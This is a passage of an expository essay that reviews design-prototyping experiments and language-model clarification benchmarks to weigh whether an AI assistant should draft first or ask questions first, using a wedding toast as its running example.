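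When teams discard a prototype, they can also lose what they learned from it. Sánchez-Villarin, Santos and colleagues note in *Getting More Out of Software Prototypes* that people often treat prototypes as disposable because the knowledge in them is hard to transfer to the finished software. If the manager approved the late-arrival box in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the developers may leave it out when they start again.

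An AI assistant's draft is normally evolutionary, because the user corrects parts of it and keeps the rest. It can therefore fail as the booking screen did, for example if someone delivers the toast with the invented story about bread still in it. A gap marked "your story about her here" would make the toast less impressive but much harder to mistake for the final version. Three opening lines in different tones are closer to a throwaway prototype. The assistant can discard all three once it knows which tone the user prefers, as long as it remembers that preference.

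### When a prototype takes minutes

Language models can now produce prototypes from a written description. In a doctoral thesis, *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff (2026) notes that detailed prototypes get better feedback from clients but take a lot of manual work, and presents several ways to reduce that work. One tool searches a collection of existing screens for those that match a description. Others use a language model to generate new screens that people can edit, and one of the tools also recommends features the person hasn't mentioned. Crowdworkers' judgements indicated that the generation methods worked well.

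When a prototype takes less work to build, it makes sense to build one earlier. The prototyping teams at UCLA had until the middle of a ten-week project to produce one prototype. A developer with a language model can bring one to the second meeting, or make one during the first, and can show several designs at once. A prototype is also easier to throw away when nobody has spent weeks on it. But a generated prototype can look finished from the start, especially if a coding agent has made it run, so clients may be even more inclined to keep it.

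Interviews are also becoming less work for developers. *LLMREI* (2025) tests three versions of a chatbot that interviews people about their requirements. The chatbot is meant to let a project question many people with little human effort. If a machine can build a prototype or conduct an interview, the developer's time is no longer a strong argument for or against prototypes, and the client's time matters more.

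Teams in the Valencia experiment spent an average of 436 minutes on the whole process, including about 60 with the client. If these figures are roughly typical, software that did all the preparation and writing instantly would save the developers more than six hours and the client none. The client could even lose time, because trying five generated prototypes for 20 minutes each would take 100 minutes, though the developer might have spent only a few minutes on each.

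Software can do some of the checking. Kolthoff distinguishes verification, which checks whether a program matches its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets people's actual needs. The thesis includes an AI agent that verifies a program by operating it much as a user would. But the agent can only check against written requirements, so if the manager never mentioned late arrivals, a booking screen that leaves them out will pass.

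The client still has to check a prototype, even one that consists only of words. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people who use programming tools wrote down what they wanted from one. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then rewrote their requirements to make them clearer and more complete, which is a small example of drafting first. The researchers asked the participants to judge the new versions, reasoning that nobody else could tell whether a requirement represented the participants' needs.

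How long it takes to judge a prototype depends on what could be wrong with it. A hotel manager can reject an ugly booking screen at a glance. But the manager may have to work through several bookings to discover that the system charges guests twice when they change rooms, and that takes just as long whether the developers built the prototype in three weeks or three minutes.

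## How does a draft shape what people ask for next?

People comment mostly on what a draft contains, so it steers their next request as well as informing it. Someone who reads a draft toast may discover that they dislike the joke about the bread. They are then likely to ask for a better joke, and may never consider a toast with no jokes. Psychologists call the influence of a first example on later judgements anchoring, and designers call the related effect on ideas fixation. Much of the evidence comes from design research, where experimenters have varied how many designs people see and how finished the designs look.

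### One design or three

Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, tested whether people judge a design differently when they can compare it with others. They drew three paper versions of a touch screen for controlling a house's temperature. All three did the same things, but one used round dials, one drop-down lists and one sliders. The 48 participants were students and recent graduates in Toronto. Twelve tried all three versions, and the other 36 tried only one, twelve per version.

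Everyone carried out the same four tasks, such as setting a programme for a holiday, while a researcher played the computer by swapping pieces of card. They then rated the design out of ten on eleven questions and said in an interview what they liked, disliked and would change. The researchers also counted the comments in half of the video recordings. These are the averages per person for each design:

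| | Dials | Lists | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, seen alone | 9.08 | 8.83 | 7.92 |
| Rating, seen with the others | 8.13 | 8.39 | 6.89 |
| Positive comments, seen alone | 6.42 | 4.75 | 5.83 |
| Positive comments, seen with the others | 2.67 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Negative comments, seen alone | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
| Negative comments, seen with the others | 2.50 | 4.08 | 5.08 |

All three ratings were lower when people could compare, although the difference for the lists was not quite statistically significant. The sliders scored lowest either way, but a team that tested only them would have seen a score of almost eight out of ten and probably felt reassured.

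Praise for each design fell partly because people with three designs to discuss had less to say about each. In total, across all three, they made about 7 positive comments and 12 negative ones, while people who saw one design made about 6 positive comments and 2 negative ones. So comparing designs made people much more critical but hardly changed how much they praised.

None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it, but three of the 12 who saw all three designs said there was one they wouldn't buy or choose. If the number of designs made no difference, there would be only about a 1.3% chance that all three people were in that group. So if an assistant drafts a single lighthearted toast, the user may ask for small changes to it when a solemn one would have suited them better.

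Tohidi and colleagues had also expected comparing designs to produce more ideas for improvement, but it did not increase the number of substantial suggestions people made about each one. Some people did borrow from one design to improve another, for instance by asking for the current temperature on the main screen, as in the version with lists. The researchers concluded that such tests are good for finding problems but poor for finding solutions. A user comparing two draft toasts can probably say which is worse, but the assistant may still have to work out how to fix it.

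Politeness may explain some of the difference. Earlier researchers had suspected that people hold back criticism to avoid seeming negative or hurting the tester's feelings. Showing three designs signals that nobody is committed to any of them. If users worry less about offending an AI assistant, this part of the effect should shrink. But someone who has seen only one design also has less idea of what a better one would be like, and this applies to a written toast as well as to a thermostat.

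### Several drafts before any feedback

The order of drafts and feedback also affects the person making the drafts. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, had 33 people, none of them professional designers, create web advertisements for a student-run design magazine. Each person made five prototypes and a final advertisement, with the same amount of time and feedback. The 17 people in the serial group received a critique after every prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes before receiving any critique, then two more before the next round of critique.

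The critiques came from a list of about 50 neutral statements about design. For each prototype, the experimenter picked three that seemed relevant. The researchers then ran all 33 final advertisements on MySpace, a social network, for 15 days, and asked the magazine's editors and advertising professionals to rate them.

The experts gave the parallel group's advertisements an average of 24.4 out of 50, against 21.7 for the serial group's. The parallel advertisements also drew 445 clicks per million showings, against 398. Dow and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the campaign produced only 501 clicks, and by a simple calculation, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The results from the first five days are more convincing, because MySpace had not yet begun to favour the more successful advertisements. In that time, each group had about 80,000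 showings, and the parallel group got 44 clicks to the serial group's 26.

People in the serial group tended to refine one idea. Independent raters scored how similar each person's advertisements were on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.25 in the serial group and 2.78 in the parallel group. But more varied sets did not lead to more clicks or higher ratings, so variety may not explain the parallel group's better results. That group could also compare critiques of three prototypes side by side, which may have taught them more about what worked.

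The two groups also took criticism differently. Nobody in the parallel group described the feedback as negative, but eight of the 17 people in the serial group did. One took a comment that the client wanted something creative and clever to mean that their advertisement was stupid. Participants' confidence in their own ability rose by 2.5 points out of 20 in the parallel group and 0.4 in the serial group.

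When an assistant drafts a toast, it acts as the designer and the user acts as the critic. Language models, like designers, can stick too closely to their first attempt. Writing several openings before hearing from the user might help a model avoid this, though an experiment on people can't establish that it does.

*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, a later study that used engineering tasks, also found that parallel prototyping led to more successful designs and a wider search. Participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so users might say they prefer one draft at a time even when several would serve them better.

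### Showing the alternatives

*Prototyping Dynamics* (Dow, Fortuna and colleagues, 2011) separated the effect of making several drafts from the effect of showing them. In the study, 84 people worked in pairs on advertisements for FaceAIDS, a health charity. Everyone first spent 30 minutes designing alone. In one group, each person made three advertisements and showed their partner all of them; in another, each made three and showed only the best; and in the last, each spent the full half hour on the one advertisement they showed. Partners then critiqued each other's work for five minutes and discussed the task for another five, before each made a final advertisement alone.

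| | Showed three | Showed the best of three | Showed the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 1,072 | 735 | 775 |
| Average rating out of 7 | 3.89 | 3.63 | 3.71 |
| Features borrowed from partners | 32 | 18 | 19 |
| Speaking turns per minute | 12.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Change in rapport | +0.89 | −1.75 | −2.11 |

The group that showed all three versions did best on every measure in the table. People who made three but showed only one did no better than those who made one. So an assistant that writes three toasts and shows only the one it judges best may give the user a better toast, but nothing to compare it with.

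The borrowed features are also evidence of steering. Partners' final advertisements resembled each other more than their first ones, and the increase was largest in the group that shared three advertisements. Steering therefore accompanied better work in this experiment. Dow and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from seeing more of the partner's ideas and how much from being less attached to one's own. A user of an AI assistant gets only the first benefit, because they haven't designed anything themselves.

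The partners could also take in an advertisement at a glance. Reading three ten-page reports would have taken the full five minutes and left no time for discussion.

### What a draft leaves out

What a draft leaves out also affects what people ask for next. *The Anatomy of Prototypes* (Lim, Stolterman and Tenenberg, 2008) describes a prototype as a filter that lets people examine some qualities of a design and leaves out the rest. A floor plan, for example, shows how the rooms of a house relate without specifying a material for the walls, so the designer can settle the layout before discussing materials.

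They list five groups of qualities that a prototype of an interactive product can let through:

- Appearance covers properties such as size, colour, shape and texture.
- Data covers what information the product holds and how it is organised.
- Functionality covers what the product can do.
- Interactivity covers how people operate it and how it responds.
- Spatial structure covers how its parts are arranged.

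The designer then chooses a material, a level of detail and a scope, which is how much of the surrounding product to include. A foam block of the right size and weight is enough to test whether someone can hold a phone and reach its buttons with one thumb. According to Lim and colleagues, the best prototype shows the possibilities and limits of an idea in the simplest and most efficient way, without distorting people's understanding of the whole. For instance, a colour scheme that looks fine as a row of swatches may look garish on a page, so the designer may have to include some of the page.

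The same reasoning applies to a wedding toast. An outline shows the user only the order of events, and three opening lines show only the tone. A complete draft shows everything at once, so the user may use their one correction on the word "bride" when the assistant most needed to know whether stories were welcome at all. But a joke shown by itself may seem crueller than it would after two minutes of affection, which is the kind of distortion Lim and colleagues warn about.

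Their account is a way of describing prototypes, based on two case studies. It doesn't show that people give better feedback on a well-chosen filter. Experiments on rough and polished prototypes come closer to testing that.

### Rough and polished drafts

Designers have long suspected that people comment on the wrong things when a design looks polished. In 1992 the designer Wong reported that colleagues and clients commented on the fonts and colours of a finished-looking prototype. Wong therefore turned computer-made designs back into paper sketches to get comments on the overall design.

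In *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (2008), Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues had 30 students each improve five web form designs, all containing 22 deliberate mistakes. One design was a hand-drawn sketch on paper. The other four appeared on a tablet computer and ranged from hand-drawn to perfectly aligned and set in Times New Roman. Students had up to 12 minutes per form and could make as many changes as they liked.

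The students made fewer changes to the more polished forms. They also corrected fewer of the deliberate mistakes, so polish discouraged useful changes as well as fussy ones. The medium mattered too, as students made an average of 3.6 more changes to the paper sketch than to the hand-drawn form on the tablet. Yet 17 of the 30 students liked the most polished form best, and 20 liked the hand-drawn form on the tablet least. An assistant that relies on users' stated preferences would therefore learn to polish its drafts, even if users corrected more in rougher ones.

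Other experiments found no such effect. In *Usability Problem Identification Using Both Low- and High-Fidelity Prototypes* (Virzi, Sokolov and Karis, 1996), 20 students looked things up in a pocket electronic encyclopedia, half on the real device and half on a paper copy whose screens the experimenter changed by hand. On average, each person ran into 38% of the known problems when using the device and 34% when using the paper copy. In a second experiment, with a telephone answering system, the figures were 40% for the working version and 46% when a researcher read the prompts aloud. Neither difference was significant. The problems that troubled many people in one version usually troubled many in the other.

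A summary by MeasuringU, a usability research firm, lists more null results. Catani and Biers (1998) found no difference in the number or severity of problems between paper, screenshots and a working program. Uceta, Dixon and Resnick (1998) also found no difference in the number of problems, but tests on paper took about 30% longer.

The studies may disagree because they counted different things. Virzi and colleagues counted the obstacles people met while doing a task, and a person who can't find the right key gets stuck whether or not the key looks finished. Yeung and colleagues counted the changes people chose to make, which depends on whether they think the design is still open to change. If so, a user who practises a polished toast aloud will still stumble over an awkward sentence, but may be less likely to ask for a different story.

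Polish can also lead people to overrate unrelated qualities. *Prototyping for context* (Deininger, Daly and colleagues, 2019) reviews examples in which people judged more attractive mobile phones easier to use and tended to rank the best-drawn toaster ideas as the most creative. A prototype that looks finished may also make people think that further comments are unwanted or can't be used.

This is a particular problem for language models because they write wild guesses in the same clean sentences as certainties. None of these experiments tested prose, so the written equivalent of a pencil sketch is an open question. Visible blanks and margin notes seem the most likely candidates because they show the user which parts are undecided.

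### Copying the first example

The classic evidence of fixation comes from Jansson and Smith's *Design Fixation* (1991). They gave engineering students and professional engineers problems to solve on paper, and showed half of them an example solution first. One problem was to design a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece, but the example had both. People who saw it produced about as many designs as the others but copied more of its features, including the ones the instructions had ruled out.

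Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Design and Other Types of Fixation*, Purcell and Gero (1996) found that mechanical engineering students copied from examples much as Jansson and Smith had described, but industrial design students showed little sign of it. Training in looking for alternatives may protect people from this, but most people who ask an assistant for a wedding toast have no such training.

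Copying doesn't always replace people's own ideas. Dow and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used the same task. Smith and colleagues found that people worked features of the examples into their designs, and suggested that this conformity limits creativity. Marsh and colleagues found that people borrowed more as they saw more examples, but that their work was just as novel overall. People seemed to borrow where they had no better idea. Borrowing like this could help an undecided user, because someone with no opinion about how a toast should end loses little by keeping the assistant's ending.

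Experiments with AI point to more worrying effects. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example than people who worked without help, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The generator could have produced many alternatives, but participants had to think of what to ask for.

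Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures, for example by describing a favourite food or festival. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* reports that suggestions from a language model moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. These participants knew their subject far better than the model did, so ignorance can't explain why the suggestions influenced them.

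A draft might change what the person wants as well as the text. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side and others with one that favoured the opposite side. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed both in their texts and in a survey afterwards. This suggests that not everyone was simply reporting a view they had already settled on.

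These results suggest that a user's satisfaction with a repaired draft is weak evidence that the draft didn't steer them. But people in all three experiments worked with images or short suggestions. None requested something, received a complete draft, and then asked for changes, so the size of the effect in that case is uncertain.

### Questions steer too

A defender of drafting first can reply that questions also influence people. In an experiment that Schwarz describes in *Self-Reports* (1999), interviewers asked people what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When interviewers offered a list of answers that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% of people chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind.

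Asking "Funny or solemn?" may have the same effect. A user who would have liked a simply grateful toast will probably choose one of the two, and the assistant will treat that choice as a firm preference. The student looking for housing made a similar mistake when she answered "apartment" to a question that didn't fit what she wanted.

The wording of a question also limits the reply when people already have a draft to discuss. In the thermostat experiment, the interviewer asked what people would change if this were the final design, which invites them to suggest repairs more than to reject it. To study drafts and questions together, Deininger and colleagues showed 45 nurses, midwives, doctors and medical students in Ghana a device for inserting contraceptive implants, in the form of a sketch, a cardboard model, a computer animation or a 3D-printed model. Both the form of the prototype and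 the type of question influenced the kind of answer people gave.

Asking first also influences what users say they want. An open question such as "What should it be like?" steers them the least, but it also gives the least help to someone who hasn't decided. Deininger and colleagues cite a project on a circumcision device in which Sabet Sarvestani and Sienko (2014) asked about a hypothetical product to avoid bias. They learned little about people's cultural concerns until they showed them physical prototypes, when the answers became much longer and better.

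A draft steers the user more broadly than a question does. A question about a toast's tone influences the user's view of tone, while a draft also influences their view of its length, structure and stories, including choices they never notice. That is a reason to ask first when the user has views that a draft could displace. But the assistant will still write a draft after the user answers, and that draft will anchor them too. It will probably be closer to what the user wanted, but this helps little if the options listed in the question led them to their answer.

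Li and colleagues found no sign that five minutes of questions from GPT-4 changed people's later judgements on average, so ordinary questions may often steer people only slightly. Nobody has measured the steering effects of both drafts and questions on the same task, with the same people and a real piece of work at the end. For now, the claim that drafts steer people more than questions do rests mainly on how much more a draft contains.

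### How many drafts, and how finished?

Showing alternatives makes criticism franker, but the user has to read them. The toast model gives a rough idea of when a second full draft is worth that effort. As before, r is the time spent on waiting for a draft and reading it, and f is the time spent on writing a correction. Let g be the chance that the second draft is right when the first is wrong. Adding the second draft costs r and saves the user a repair, f + r, with probability g. It saves time overall only if

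g(f + r) > r.

If a draft takes two minutes to read and a correction takes half a minute to write, adding a second draft saves time only if that draft is the right one more than 80% of the time. That is impossible if the assistant puts its most likely guess first, because the second guess then can't be right more than half the time. More generally, a second full draft can save time only when reading it takes less time than writing a correction, which is often true of a logo or an advertisement but rarely of a page of text.

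Tohidi and colleagues found that people judge more critically when they can compare, a benefit the formula leaves out. When the first toast has a 70% chance of being right, two complete toasts take a minute and a quarter longer on average than drafting once, so the comparison has to be worth at least that much time. It may well be for a speech that someone will give once in front of people they know, but it isn't for a routine email.

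Short samples are a better choice for most writing. Two opening lines let the user compare tones in half a minute. The theorem about sets of options implies that each should be one some users would choose. Each extra sample adds reading time and usually matches a less likely preference than the one before. The experiments compared one with three and didn't test other numbers, so they give no reason to think three is best.

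One full draft makes more sense when the assistant is fairly sure of the main choices, or when the user needs something usable at once. But the user will probably accept the draft's overall approach and correct only the details. The assistant can counteract this by naming an alternative in a sentence, such as "I've built this around a funny story; it could also be a plain thank-you to her." This shows the user that the approach is still open, though it is untested whether one sentence works as well as a second design.

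How finished a draft should be depends on what the user will do with it. If they are giving a toast tonight, a deliberately rough draft only leaves them with work to do. If the assistant mainly wants to learn what they prefer, it should finish the parts it needs a reaction to and leave the rest visibly open. A toast with a polished opening, a gap for a family story and a one-line note on how it might end takes less time to read than a complete one.

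## Do language models do better by answering first or asking first?

In direct comparisons on language models, asking first leads to fewer wrong guesses but longer conversations. Which strategy scores better depends largely on whether the user can correct a wrong answer. Most of the test requests are factual questions, database queries or charts, which have right answers, so the results apply only loosely to requests that don't, such as writing a wedding toast.

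### When the user can correct a wrong answer

The most direct comparison comes from Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft. The model has up to ten turns, and in each it can either answer or ask a question. A simulated user answers the model's questions based on a fixed list of preferences. If the model's answer violates any of them, the user names every violated preference and the model tries again. The conversation ends once an answer satisfies every preference.

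For example, "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" could be about the Portuguese player or the Brazilian one. If the model answers about the wrong player, the user says which one they meant and the model answers again. A model that asks first gets the same information before it answers.

Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, on three collections of ambiguous requests. AmbigQA has general-knowledge questions, Ambrosia asks for database queries, and nvBench 2.0 asks for charts. In one condition, the model had no guidance about ambiguity and nearly always answered straight away. In another, the researchers told it to clarify every ambiguity first and assume nothing. A third used a tuned prompt with rules about when to ask. Apart from accuracy and clean conversations, the figures are averages per conversation:

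| | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no guidance | 63.47% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.84% |
| AmbigQA, told to ask | 59.80% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.61% |
| AmbigQA, tuned prompt | 64.68% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.49% |
| Ambrosia, no guidance | 66.20% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 36.04% |
| Ambrosia, told to ask | 61.66% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 17.36% |
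| Ambrosia, tuned prompt | 68.72% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 44.78% |
| nvBench 2.0, no guidance | 69.48% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 19.90% |
| nvBench 2.0, told to ask | 70.06% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 29.63% |
| nvBench 2.0, tuned prompt | 69.30% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 32.03% |

A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions. Accuracy refers to the final answer, after any corrections. It stays well below 100% because a model can correctly identify which Ronaldo the user means and still get the number of goals wrong.

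On AmbigQA, instructing the model to ask prevented about one wrong assumption in every two conversations, but more than doubled the number of turns. Many of the extra questions were bad. The model would split a point the user had already settled into finer points and ask about those, or ask the user to confirm something it had understood correctly. For charts, the table's columns limit what the model can ask about, which left fewer chances for such questions. The instruction added only half a turn there and produced more clean conversations than giving no guidance.

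Dutta and colleagues wrote the tuned prompt by having a coding assistant review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations and turn the recurring mistakes into rules. Under these rules, the model should ask only about real ambiguities, accept each answer as final, and put all its questions in one message. The last rule is the opposite of Anthropic's limit of one question per reply. The tuned prompt produced the largest number of clean conversations on all three collections, but the 600 conversations came from those same collections, so it may do less well elsewhere. IntentSim, in which the model asks a question when simulated users disagree about what a request means, made little difference here.

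The table counts turns, which makes the case for answering first look stronger than it is when drafts are long. An AmbigQA answer is one or two words, so the user can reject a wrong one at a glance. In the toast model, a wrong draft wastes two and a half minutes and a question takes half a minute. At those rates, the extra questions on AmbigQA would take about as long as the wrong drafts they prevented, and the extra questions about charts would save time overall.

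The test also puts guessing at a disadvantage because it gives every interpretation of a request equal weight. Zhang and Choi found that asking helped much less when they weighted interpretations by how likely people were to have meant them.

### When the first answer is final

Asking looks better when the user can't correct the answer. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built RegretBench, a test in which the model may ask up to five questions but its answer ends the conversation. Each conversation earns a reward:

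R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model settles on the meaning the user intended and 0 if it doesn't. C is a small penalty for every token (a word or part of a word) the assistant writes. P is the sum of other penalties, for things like irrelevant questions, redundant questions and failing to answer in time. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right meaning 84% of the time, and its average reward was 0.84 − 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.66.

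Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a planner that knows the possible meanings and which questions would tell them apart. Normalised regret is the share of the planner's advantage over answering immediately that the model fails to capture. A model scores 0 if it does as well as the planner, 1 if it does only as well as the best immediate answer, and more than 1 if it does worse.

On general questions, 14 of the 16 model set-ups scored below 1, so asking usually helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 0.58. Both asked fewer than 1.5 questions per conversation. One of the two exceptions, K2-V2, almost never asked and found the right meaning only 39% of the time, compared with 64% to 84% for the rest. The other, K2-Think V2, found the right meaning 74% of the time, but it asked about four questions per conversation and wrote so much that its average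 reward was −4.24.

However, Ta and colleagues had removed the requests where guessing works best. They kept a request only if its ambiguity was visible, no meaning was dominant, and clarification would change the answer. They excluded "What is Neymar known for?" because hardly anybody means a different Neymar, but kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that name. This is a sensible way to test how well models clarify, but it can't show how often an assistant should ask in everyday use.

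The reward also falls as the assistant writes more, but it doesn't account for the user's time. Asking "Who will be in the room?" barely lowers it, even if the user has to call their mother to find out.

Asking questions helped less when the simulated users were less cooperative. Qwen 3.5 Flash had a normalised regret of 0.75 with cooperative users, 0.96 with vague ones and 1.00 with users who sometimes contradicted themselves. A regret of 1.00 means that the model did no better by asking than it would have by answering immediately. Llama 4 Maverick's regret rose less, from 0.74 to 0.85.

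Asking questions helped even less with product recommendations, where the user's tastes matter and the assistant has to find the one product they want. On average, none of the three models tested gained much from asking first, even though the users were cooperative. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. Writing a toast is more like recommending a product than answering a question about a fort, so the benefit of asking on factual questions may not carry over to it.

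### How the rules decide the winner

These two tests seem to disagree, but their rules explain much of the difference. Suppose a question about Fort Amsterdam has two equally likely meanings, and the model knows the facts about both forts:

| | Answer first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is final | Right half the time, in 1 turn | Always right, in 2 turns |
| User can correct it | Always right, in 1.5 turns on average | Always right, in 2 turns |

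Asking first works better if the answer is final, unless each turn carries a very large penalty. If the user can correct the answer, both strategies reach the right answer, but answering first takes fewer turns.

Under the rules of Dutta and colleagues, answering first never takes more turns than asking first, however many ambiguities a request has, unless the model mishandles a correction. Their simulated user names every violated preference at once, so a model that uses corrections properly needs at most two turns, while asking first takes at least two. Asking first can otherwise do better only by making fewer wrong assumptions. Real users are less thorough. Someone may object to a joke about the bread in the first draft of a toast and notice only in the second that it never thanks the hosts.

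Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested one agent under both rules. Their agent, REVOIR, estimates the value of information before each reply:

1. It lists five things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
2. It proposes five questions and simulates how a user with each meaning would answer them.
3. It estimates how good its answer would be after each reply, and subtracts the cost of the words that both sides have to read or write.
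4. It compares the best question with answering now. If the user can correct it, the value of answering now includes what it would learn from a correction.

For the last step, REVOIR calculates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning, which is the same 1 − p as in the toast model.

The researchers ran the agent on ambiguous factual questions using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. They compared it with ReAct, which has the model reason before each step, and with an entropy rule, which has the agent keep asking until it is sure enough of the meaning. REVOIR appears twice because users can set how many words they are willing to read and write per message before the agent applies a penalty.

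| | Questions, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score, answer final | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, low word limit | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, high word limit | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.541 | 0.568 |
| Entropy rule | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.522 | 0.541 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, and it scored slightly higher. The other two methods asked more. ReAct scored slightly better than REVOIR with corrections, but it needed more than twice as many questions and corrections as the version with the low limit.

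The score differences look tiny because the scale is compressed. A model that answered directly, with no questions or corrections, scored 0.495, while a model that only had to put the correct answer in its own words scored 0.619. REVOIR with the low limit closed about a third of this gap when its answer was final, and a little over half when the user could correct it.

REVOIR asked one question per conversation on average, even when corrections were available. The experiment didn't include an agent that always answered first and then took corrections, so it can't show whether that question was worth asking. It does show that an assistant should ask less when corrections are easy, which most of the other methods failed to do.

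Asking selectively can also work better than always asking when the answer is final. In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other people's preferences, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of these preferences, about six points more than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, but it asked about an eleventh as many questions.

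More reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4-mini better at deciding when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, it asked very few questions at the higher settings, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra effort to refine its answer to its first interpretation of the question.

### Answering every reading at once

An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between answering and asking by covering several readings of a question in one reply. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, GPT-5.4-mini named Edmund Gwenn, from the 1947 film. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from that film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions or took corrections.

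The scoring helps explain this, because it didn't penalise an answer for length or for covering interpretations the user hadn't meant. Dutta and colleagues instead count each extra answer in a reply as a separate turn, so covering several interpretations gains nothing. Neither rule fits every task. A user can find the right actor in a list of four within seconds, but would need eight minutes to read four toasts.

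### Do models ask too seldom?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues argue in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) that language models ask far too few questions. They took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant, removed information from them, and checked how models responded. In their example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of these very vague requests, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

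The researchers count a question as the right response to every vague request, so these percentages only confirm that models tend to draft instead of asking. To find out whether this tendency does harm, they measured coverage, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the final answer with the complete request. An answer loses marks if it leaves out something the user wanted or makes unsupported assumptions. As in RegretBench, the user can't correct an answer.

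Qwen3.5-27B had a coverage of 0.38 on the very vague requests. After the researchers trained it to ask, it asked questions on 91% of them and its coverage rose to 0.67. But its coverage of complete requests also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74, although it asked questions on only 5% of those. Asking can't explain most of the improvement on complete requests, so the training must have changed the answers in other ways too.

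The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-27B without any training, adding only a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. On very vague requests, the model then asked a question about 47% of the time, and coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Coverage rose only from 0.49 to 0.52 on requests that kept all their details but no longer made clear what kind of task the user wanted, and it stayed about the same on complete requests. Asking therefore seems to help most when nearly everything is missing. However, the prompt also led the model to ask a question in response to 43% of the complete requests, which didn't need one.

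Yang and colleagues found that models reliably meet many unstated requirements, which gives more support to guessing. The two studies are compatible because they left out different kinds of information. Yang and colleagues left out requirements that would be plausible for anyone doing the job, which a model can often infer from convention. Zhang, Bao and colleagues removed details that one particular person had asked for. A model can't infer from convention that someone wants five bullet points about economics, just as it can't infer that the bride's grandmother taught her to bake.

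### A good question doesn't guarantee a good answer

Asking helps only if the model can use the reply. Su and Healey (2026) tested this in *Clarification Is Not Enough* with questions about companies' accounts. In one example, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales, and the assistant has to ask which product they mean. The user says frozen kefir, and the model must then find two figures in a table and calculate the increase, 12.76%.

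Before training, the two models Su and Healey used, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. After training, they asked for it on roughly 70% of ambiguous questions. But when they asked, Llama's final answer was correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification has become the bottleneck.

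That conclusion needs some qualification because the models also did poorly on clear questions, answering 38% and 36% of them correctly, so weak arithmetic or table reading may account for many of the failures. The simulated user also replied "irrelevant" unless the model's question matched the expected one, so some failures came from asking the wrong thing. Both models are much smaller than the ones most people use, but GPT-5.4 had a milder version of the same problem on AmbigQA, where more than a third of its final answers were wrong under every strategy. Users have more reason to be annoyed by a bad toast if they had to answer three questions first.

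### Errors that outlast the correction

Drafting first relies on the model to fix a wrong draft when the user supplies what was missing. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models were often bad at this. They split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

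Laban and colleagues attributed much of the drop to models that assumed missing details and attempted a full solution too early. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover. For example, an assistant might write a three-minute toast before learning that the speaker has only 30 seconds. It might then trim a few sentences from a story in the toast when it should cut the whole story.

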